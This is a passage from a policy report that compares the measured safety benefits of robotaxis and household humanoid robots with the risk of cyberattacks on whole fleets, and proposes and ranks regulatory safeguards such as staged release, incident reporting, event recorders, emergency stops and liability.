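These are the company's own calculations, although they use crash reports that federal rules require. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body financed by American car insurers, made an independent comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between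 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60 to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The IIHS study is a preprint, and its judgements about the crash reports are subjective. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The study also provides little evidence about deaths, because Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles and would have had only about one at the human rate. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*.

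Some critics say the average human driver is too easy a comparison. They argue that a comparison with old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Insurance claims partly answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, with 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for new cars with driver assistance.

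The results don't carry over to other companies. Waymo is the only one that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, so it can compare only the mix of crash types. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the open-source driving software Autoware in simulation and on a test track. The software crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

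### Hazardous work, care and housework

Evidence from hazardous work is much weaker. Recorded Future reports that Sellafield, a nuclear site in England, is deploying four-legged robots to reduce workers' exposure to radiation during decommissioning. The benefit is plausible, since workers avoid the radiation in a contaminated room by sending a robot instead, but Recorded Future gives no figure for the dose avoided. It also cites BMW's statement that a humanoid robot helped produce more than 30,000 cars, but that figure measures output and doesn't show whether any worker was spared an injury.

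One of the larger trials of care robots tested PARO, a robotic seal for people with dementia. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle et al., 2017) compared PARO with usual care and with the same toy with its robotic functions switched off, among 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes. PARO did somewhat better than usual care on mood and agitation, but it outperformed the switched-off toy only in how much the residents engaged with it. Results from a robot that sits on someone's lap are also a poor guide to what a humanoid carer could do. Robot arms mounted on wheelchairs can help people with disabilities eat and drink, but researchers have mostly tested them with small groups.

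No published trial appears to have measured whether a household humanoid prevents injuries, saves carers' time or lets people live at home for longer. Recorded Future quotes a Bank of America estimate that up to three billion humanoids could be in operation by 2060, but this estimate is not evidence that the robots would be beneficial.

### Expected harm and the unknown rate of attack

The expected harm per robot per year is *a · s · h*, where *a* is the number of attempted attacks per robot per year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a successful attack. For a fleet of *N* robots, the expected harm per year is *N · a · s · h*. As an invented example, suppose a million robots are in use, one attempt in ten succeeds, and one success in 100 injures someone. Attacks would then injure an average of one person every 1,000 years if *a* is one in a million,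 but ten people a year if *a* is one in 100.

Nobody can say which value is closer, because there is no confirmed case of a patch or a false sensor signal used maliciously against a household robot in service. Past data would also be unreliable, because *a* depends on people's decisions and can rise when someone publishes a working tool, when a war begins, or when robots become common enough to be worth attacking.

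Multiplying three averages can also give too low an answer. An attacker prefers methods that work and can choose a moment when the robot is holding something hot or standing at the top of the stairs, so attempts cluster where *s* and *h* are high.

One way round the problem is to ask how many successful attacks would cancel the benefit. If a robot prevents an amount of harm *b* per year, it does more good than harm as long as

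*a · s < b / h*

Waymo's figures allow a rough version of this calculation. Its cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace and at the company's estimated crash rates, they avoid some 620 injury crashes a year, including about 40 serious ones. Infobae puts the fleet at nearly 4,000 cars. An attack would therefore cancel a year's reduction in injury crashes if it made about one car in six injure someone. If every crash it caused led to a serious injury, an attack on about 1% of the fleet would cancel the year's reduction in serious crashes.

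No such calculation is possible for a household humanoid, because *b* is as poorly known as *a*.

### When one flaw reaches 100,000 robots

Expected harm also leaves out whether the harm arrives steadily or all at once. Two invented fleets of a million robots each illustrate the difference. In the first, every robot has a separate 0.1% chance of being compromised each year. In the second, all the risk comes from a shared flaw that lets an attacker into 100,000 robots at the same time in one year out of 100. Both fleets average 1,000 compromised robots a year. The last row assumes, also for illustration, that the manufacturer can secure 500 robots a day.

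| | Separate risks | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Most years | 940 to 1,060 | 0 |
| Worst year in 100 | About 1,100 | 100,000 |
| Chance of ten years with no compromised robot | Practically zero | 90% |
| Time needed to secure them | About three new cases a day, each handled the same day | 200 days |

If one compromised robot in 1,000 seriously injured someone, each fleet would average one such injury a year. If the robots were compromised separately, a hospital would see a case now and then. An attack on the shared flaw could injure 100 people in one day, and more if the attacker kept control of the robots while they waited to be fixed.

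In a larger fleet, losses from separate risks become more predictable, but losses from a shared risk do not. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a version of this for AI agents in finance that run on the same underlying model. Financial reserves for bad years must cover the common shock in full, however many agents there are. Some common risk remains even when every agent runs a different model, if the agents react to one another and the strength of their reactions depends on shared conditions. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) gives an example for robots, in which many humanoids transmit at the same moment and the information they share becomes out of date for several of them at once.

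Robotaxis have already failed in groups. More than 100 of Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan one evening in 2026, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road (Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026)). Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions without working lights, but they sent remote staff so many confirmation requests at once that replies were delayed and cars blocked the streets (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026)). The staff could handle ordinary requests but not a sudden surge, which an attacker could cause deliberately.

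A shared system can also be quick to repair. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines insurance for AI agents, argues that rapid patching lowers the risk of many losses at once. Shark's repair of its vacuums' cloud service fits that argument. The argument is weaker when the attacker has root access and can block the update, or when the flaw is in a sensor that nobody can replace remotely. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* adds that current designs protect each robot individually and have no coordinated way to quarantine a fleet.

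A good safety record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare attack that affects many robots at once. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. If its fleet had a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic attack of this kind, it would still have a 94% chance of going six years without one.

### Deploying robots once they are safer than people

The best-known case for early deployment is *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. They note that more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. They argue that self-driving cars improve by driving, so a ban on imperfect cars would lead to more deaths both during the ban and afterwards, because the cars would start improving later.

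In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios examined. These results come from a model and depend on assumptions about how fast the cars improve and how many people buy them. Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, though RAND says this had no influence on the report.

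Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, an organisation of American state safety offices. He similarly objects to expecting machines to be flawless while accepting the record of human drivers (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

The argument for deploying robots without longer testing is strong where they replace a dangerous human activity and someone has measured the difference. Another reason to deploy them is that some problems appear only in use. Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for. Longer laboratory testing might not have found these problems.

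But manufacturers learn much less about attacks from ordinary use, because a car encounters roadworks in normal driving and a laser only if someone attacks it with one. Researchers learn more by buying a robot and trying to break into it, as they did with the Unitree G1, and they need only a handful of robots rather than a million.

RAND lists cybersecurity as a separate issue from the safety it modelled. An attack could also eliminate the benefits of deployment. Kalra warns that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the self-driving programmes of Uber and Cruise. Kalra thinks the right moment for deployment is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

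RAND's two scenarios give a rough idea of how large that risk would have to be to justify waiting. Let *q* be the chance that early deployment leads to an attack that ends self-driving cars for good before they have saved anyone. Early deployment then saves *(1 − q) · 1.1 million* lives on average, which is more than the 580,000 saved by waiting if *q* is below 47%. The calculation is crude and ignores the people hurt in the attack, but it suggests that fear of a backlash alone is a weak reason to hold back a technology that prevents many deaths.

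That conclusion doesn't apply to a humanoid that carries dishes, since very few people die doing that task. Supporters of such a robot would first have to show what harm it prevents.

### Waiting until robustness is shown

Recorded Future argues that manufacturers must secure robots before widespread deployment "locks in insecure architectures at scale". Liu, Wang and colleagues want independent tests of driving behaviour before autonomous vehicles become widespread. After the San Francisco power cut, Philip Koopman said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Neither Koopman nor Liu and colleagues were discussing attackers, but their reasoning also applies to attacks, because operators should have to plan for rare events that affect the whole fleet.

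The best reason to wait is the risk of irreversible harm. A software update can fix a flaw, but it can't heal an injury or recall a leaked video of someone's bedroom. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* shows mathematically that, in its model, controls that only detect a problem afterwards do not lower the minimum level of irreversible harm. Home robots also stay in use for years, so a vulnerable sensor sold today may still be in use when attacking it becomes cheap.

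Delaying deployment also harms people, though. If Waymo's estimates are right, withdrawing its cars for a year would lead to about 620 more injury crashes, assuming that people drove the same miles themselves. The number could be lower, because robotaxis may add traffic.

No test can rule out every attack, so requiring proof that a robot is secure could become a permanent ban. Requiring a search for attacks with a fixed budget avoids this because the search ends. Waiting for such a search would delay few measured benefits of household humanoids, so the case for waiting is much stronger for them than for robotaxis.

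### Setting, consent and bystanders

The answer should vary with the setting, in line with Prather and Keller's view of humanoids, so that a nuclear site and a nursery aren't treated alike. At Sellafield, the robot spares a worker exposure to radiation, the public is kept out, and the people nearby are trained staff. Early use makes sense there, provided a hijacked robot can't damage anything that contains radioactive material.

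Consent is hard to apply as a standard here. Someone who buys a humanoid robot accepts a risk in return for a benefit, but a visiting child, a neighbour or a delivery driver has not agreed to it. Even the buyer's consent is poorly informed if the manufacturer doesn't publish the results of attack tests. Each purchase also adds to the number of robots with the same flaws, which makes those flaws more attractive to attackers and raises the risk for people who never chose a robot.

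In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk they have not agreed to is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Under this test, the exposure is not justified merely because others gain more than the person loses.

Robotaxis may pass this test even for people who never ride in one. Waymo estimates that its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. Waymo says an earlier peer-reviewed study by its researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found reductions of 92%, 82% and 82%. Independent evidence is more limited. Teoh and colleagues counted only one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo's rates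 differed from those of human drivers.

A humanoid robot in the flat next door offers a neighbour no comparable benefit. Its owner could reasonably accept a risk of broken plates or even a bruise, but not a risk that the robot will injure a guest or infect other robots in the building.

The most difficult case is a person with a severe disability who could live at home with a robot but would otherwise live in an institution. If deployment were delayed, that person would lose years of independence, a loss not counted in crash statistics. Their consent is a good reason to allow a greater risk to themselves than a regulator would accept for an ordinary buyer. But their consent does not cover visiting carers and grandchildren, so the robot would still have to meet the stricter limit whenever someone else is within reach.

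## Which other safeguards could regulators and developers require?

Testing a robot before sale can't account for attacks invented later, or for a manufacturer that stops repairing its robots. Other safeguards govern where people may use a robot, how its maker deals with flaws, and who pays for injuries. Regulators could impose most of them by law. Large buyers can also write them into contracts, and Recorded Future advises companies to view a robot manufacturer less favorably if it answers security questions vaguely.

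### Release in stages, from workplace to home

A regulator could license a humanoid robot first for fenced workplaces, then for public places with a trained supervisor, and only then for homes. This limits the harm from every kind of attack, including unknown ones, because few untrained people are within the robot's reach while its weaknesses are being discovered.

California issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and using them in public service. It can also withdraw permits, as it did in October 2023 after a car run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian.

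Hours without harm are a sensible criterion for ordinary failures. By the *3/n* rule for clean trials, a hundred robots that each work 300 hours without a harmful contact would show a rate below one in 10,000 hours. That takes less than eight working weeks. Those hours reveal little about attacks, so a regulator could add three conditions, with figures that are only illustrative:

- an independent team with a fixed budget can no longer make the robot exceed its force limits,
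- the maker has delivered a security repair to 95% of its robots within 14 days,
- the emergency stop works on the floors and stairs of the next setting.

Manufacturers learn little about toddlers and pets from testing robots in warehouses, which is a reason to begin the home stage with a few hundred supervised households, but not to skip the earlier stages. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, written by an American product liability lawyer, reports that Figure AI put its Figure 03 into homes for early testing in late 2025, while 1X Technologies began selling its NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. The lawyer finds no coherent US framework for such robots, so the companies largely decide when to put them in homes.

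### Security updates when the maker fails

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will normally require at least five years of updates, but a humanoid may stay in use for longer. Legislators could instead require updates for the working life the maker states at sale. These updates would address flaws in software and networks, and would include models retrained against new adversarial patches.

Such a duty doesn't help if the company no longer exists. Embodied, the American maker of the children's companion robot Moxie, ran out of money in late 2024 and warned owners that the robots would stop working without its cloud service. It later released software that let owners run a replacement server themselves. The bankruptcy of a humanoid maker could be worse, because its robots might keep operating with a known Bluetooth flaw that nobody repairs.

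Regulators could require each maker to place its source code, the means to sign updates and enough money for software repairs in escrow with an independent body, which would take over support if the maker fails. If a repair team costs $1 million a year, ten years of support adds $200 to the price of each robot for a company that sells 50,000, but $10,000 for one that sells 1,000. Small firms would probably have to share a software platform and its repair team. Attackers would also target the signing key, because whoever holds it can install any software on every robot. Splitting the key among five holders, three of whom must approve each update, makes it much harder to steal.

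### Disclosure rules and bug bounties

Unitree's very different responses to UniPwn and UniBLEed show how much a company's cooperation matters. A regulator could require every maker to answer vulnerability reports by a deadline and to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. The United Kingdom already requires a published contact for such reports.

Makers could also offer a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they report. DJI apparently paid $30,000 for the flaw that exposed its vacuums. Makers may fear a flood of worthless reports now that AI models make it easy to produce suspected flaws, but they can discourage these by paying only for flaws demonstrated on a real robot. Publishing a flaw can also help attackers, so researchers usually give the maker time to repair it first.

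Bug bounties mostly cover software. A robot maker could also pay people who find a printed pattern or false sensor signal that makes its robot exceed a force limit. Their findings would provide evidence about physical harm, which most experiments with adversarial patches lack.

### Reporting incidents whatever their cause

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the data. The independent comparison of Waymo with human drivers depended on those reports. NHTSA can also penalize companies for incomplete reports. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after omitting from its reports that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

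The rule works partly because a company must report a crash without first deciding what caused it. The EU's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities lacks this advantage. A rule for robots could require makers to report every injury, every fall near a person and every case of unauthorised access, whatever the cause. It should also require them to report operating hours, because ten falls in 1,000 hours is a much worse record than ten in a million.

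In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission would be the natural agency to require public incident reports for home robots. It already requires companies to report hazardous products within 24 hours of learning of them, but it keeps most of those reports confidential. Makers could object to the paperwork, and residents could object to having events in their homes made public. Monthly summaries of minor incidents would reduce the paperwork, and published reports could protect residents' privacy by leaving out names, addresses and images.

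### Recorders that can separate an attack from a fault

Robots could carry a data recorder that keeps roughly the last minute of data and saves it after a fall, a hard contact or an emergency stop. The EU has required a simpler version in all new cars since July 2024. The Machinery Regulation will require software records for robots, but these would not reveal sensor spoofing, so regulators would have to require raw sensor data as well.

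Suppose a robot's arm hits a visitor. If the motors received a command that the policy never issued, investigators would look for an intruder or a bug in the control software. If the policy did issue the command, they could run the recorded images through the same version of the model, then cover any suspicious pattern and run them again. If the model then produced a normal movement, the pattern probably contributed to the accident. They could then try random patterns of the same size to judge whether someone had optimised the original or the model was just easy to distract. If the visitor appears in the camera images but not in the LiDAR data, investigators may find a stream of pulses from another source in the raw echoes.

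According to Mondaq, lawyers in an injury case would need much the same material: decision logs, sensor data and the exact version of the model. Storage is cheap, since four cameras recording 1 megabyte a second each and a LiDAR recording 5 megabytes a second produce about half a gigabyte a minute.

Privacy is the more serious drawback. Continuously overwriting the data and encrypting what remains would reduce the risk, though a visitor may still appear in a saved recording. An intruder with root access could also try to erase the evidence, so the recorder needs its own chip that accepts new data but rejects commands to delete it.

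### Basic functions without a cloud account

The flaws at DJI, Shark and Energize Lab exposed whole fleets because the robots depended on a central server. A law on connected products could require a robot to stop, dock and do its basic work without an account. If owners never connected the robot, an attacker in another country could not reach it, although someone with a Bluetooth transmitter or a printed sign still could. This is feasible for simple machines, since some robot vacuums start at the press of a button.

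Offline operation is harder for humanoids. According to Mondaq, NEO is roughly 60 to 70% autonomous, and a person in California wearing a virtual reality headset does the rest. Such a robot would do far less without a connection. Requiring only basic functions to work offline would still leave the owner with a usable machine if the server fails. Offline robots also miss software fixes, so the owner needs a way to install signed updates by hand.

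### A stop that bystanders can reach

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici's *SoK* calls humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because people can walk up to them in hospitals, factories and public places. Those people need a way to halt a robot without an app or a password. Safety rules already require an emergency stop on most industrial machines, and regulators could extend this requirement to any robot strong enough to injure someone. If the stop's circuit is independent of the main computer, it can halt the robot whether the cause is an adversarial patch, a backdoor or a break-in.

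To press a stop button on the robot's chest, a person has to come within reach of its arms. Stop buttons could also be mounted on walls in public places, and the robot could stop whenever it loses their radio signal, so that jamming the signal does not disable the stop. A spoken "stop" works better as a supplement to the buttons than as a replacement, because ultrasonic noise can drown it out.

Anyone can also misuse such a button, so on a humanoid it should make the robot crouch or sit before it cuts the power. A prankster could then interrupt the robot's work but would be less likely to hurt anybody. Wheeled robots can have this button now, but humanoids first need a reliable emergency movement.

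### Remote shutdown by the maker

In the earlier example of a shared flaw, an attacker controls 100,000 robots and the maker can secure 500 a day. Each robot waits 100 days on average, so the attacker has ten million robot-days of control. A remote command that halted the whole fleet within an hour would cut this to about 4,200 at most. No other measure limits such an attack so quickly, but an intruder with root access could block the command unless it goes to a separate receiver that can stop the motors.

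The same command would let an attacker, or a government with power over the maker, halt every robot at once. If 5% of those 100,000 humanoids were walking and the command cut their power, 5,000 would fall. If it made those 5,000 sit down first and 99% managed it, 50 would fall. The breakdown of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan suggests how disruptive even a stop without falls could be.

A regulator that required remote shutdown should also require that two separate organisations approve each shutdown and that the robots stop in a controlled way. The maker could halt 1% of the fleet first and watch for problems for a few minutes before stopping the rest. Some users, including people with disabilities, would still lose help they rely on. Recorded Future describes a hypothetical munitions factory that loses weeks of output after withdrawing 100 hijacked robots, and recommends that companies work out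 the cost of downtime before they need to remove robots. A care service would need a plan for sending human carers in place of the robots.

### Liability for software and security defects

Liability gives makers a financial reason to prevent attacks that no rule anticipates. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly extends strict liability to software and AI, and member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026). Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that a defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was negligent. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date.

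Courts must consider a product's cybersecurity when they judge whether it is defective. If an intruder used a missing login check to make a robot knock someone over, the maker would still be liable even though the intruder also caused the injury. The maker can also be liable for failing to supply a security update. When the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely. Importers can be liable when the maker is outside the EU.

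Adversarial patches are a less certain case, because a court would have to decide how much resistance to them the public is entitled to expect. In most member states, a maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product. That defence is weak when researchers have already published the attack. The directive covers injury, damaged property and corrupted data, but a leaked bedroom video does not by itself create a claim under it.

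The Legal 500 reports that US courts increasingly apply product liability to software and to robots supplied as a service. It cites a Miami jury's $329 million verdict against Tesla in August 2025 over a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system. The verdict shows how large awards can be, although no attacker was involved in the crash. Mondaq predicts disputes over which supplier is responsible and what counts as the "design" of a robot that keeps learning after sale.

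### Compulsory insurance

Holding a maker liable does little for victims if the maker is bankrupt, so legislators could require insurance before sale, as most countries do for cars. According to Mondaq, a single existing policy may not cover all the harm a robot causes. A homeowner's policy might cover a visitor's injury but probably not the robot's recording of that visitor, while most cyber policies exclude bodily injury.

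Insurers may object that they lack the data to price attacks. A flaw shared across a fleet also makes cover expensive, even when the average loss is small. Suppose a fleet of a million robots has a 1% chance each year of an attack that injures 100 people, at a cost of $1 million per injury. The average loss is $1 million a year, or $1 per robot, but the insurer must have $100 million available. If holding that capital costs 8% a year, the premium rises to about $9 per robot. That is affordable, but it depends on the 1% figure, which is a guess. Regulators could sensibly start with a modest compulsory minimum and a shared pool for attacks on whole fleets, while they gather better figures from incident reports.

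### What makers of home humanoids have published

Robot makers have published more about padding than about defences against attackers. Figure, for example, emphasises the Figure 03's foam-covered limbs and fingertip sensors that respond to 3 grams. But the GhostTac experiments on other robot hands showed that sensitive sensors are not necessarily robust.

1X has said owners must approve a session before an operator can connect to NEO, and can mark rooms as off limits. These are useful promises, but they depend on access checks like the one missing from DJI's server. Tesla has said its Optimus programme focuses mainly on learning and data collection. None of these statements includes a measured result from an attack, so buyers can't use them to compare how well the robots resist one.

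### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

Robert Gruendel sued Figure AI in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)). His suit relies on California laws that protect employees who report safety problems, according to the French law firm DDG.

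Gruendel alleges that the Figure 02, the model before the current one, produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold in impact tests, enough to fracture a skull. In *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Thubron reports his claim that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator door. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Gruendel also alleges that Figure had no incident-reporting system when he arrived in 2024, dropped the certification of an emergency stop, and weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors. Gizmodo reports that the complaint also alleges that two executives disliked written product requirements.

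Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company told him the reason was a change in business direction, weeks after giving him a raise and a favourable review. If true, this would support his claim of retaliation but would not confirm his measurements of the robot. No verdict or settlement appears to be public, so the allegations remain unproven.

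The suit concerns malfunctions, not attacks, but an intruder who took over a robot could use whatever force its motors allow. In May 2026, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the company would soon lease robots to households for about $600 a month. Those households would learn more from an outside measurement of the current model's impact force than from either side's account of the old model.

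### Which measures could come first

The ranking below starts with the measures that regulators or developers could apply soonest and with the least new research. The dates are estimates unless a law sets them.

| Rank | Measure | Earliest use | Dependence on unsolved research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure rules and bounties | Now | None |
| 2 | Incident reporting | Within a year of an order | Little, if reports need not name a cause |
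| 3 | Liability for software defects | EU products sold after 9 December 2026 | Little for break-ins; more for patches |
| 4 | Updates for the robot's life, with escrow | One to two years | Little; mainly a question of cost |
| 5 | Basic functions without a cloud account | Next models | Little for vacuums; more for humanoids |
| 6 | Event recorders | Next hardware generation | Some, to recognise patches and backdoors |
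| 7 | Compulsory insurance | Two to three years | Considerable, to price attacks on whole fleets |
| 8 | Release in stages | Workplace stage now; home stage later | Considerable, to set criteria for homes |
| 9 | Local stop | Now for wheeled robots; later for humanoids | High for humanoids, which need a safe way down |
| 10 | Remote shutdown | After a reliable local stop | High for humanoids, and the command itself needs protection |

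The two stops rank low only because of humanoids. For a robot vacuum or a wheeled base with a braked arm, a local stop belongs at the top of the list, and regulators could require it on such robots before walking robots are ready for it.
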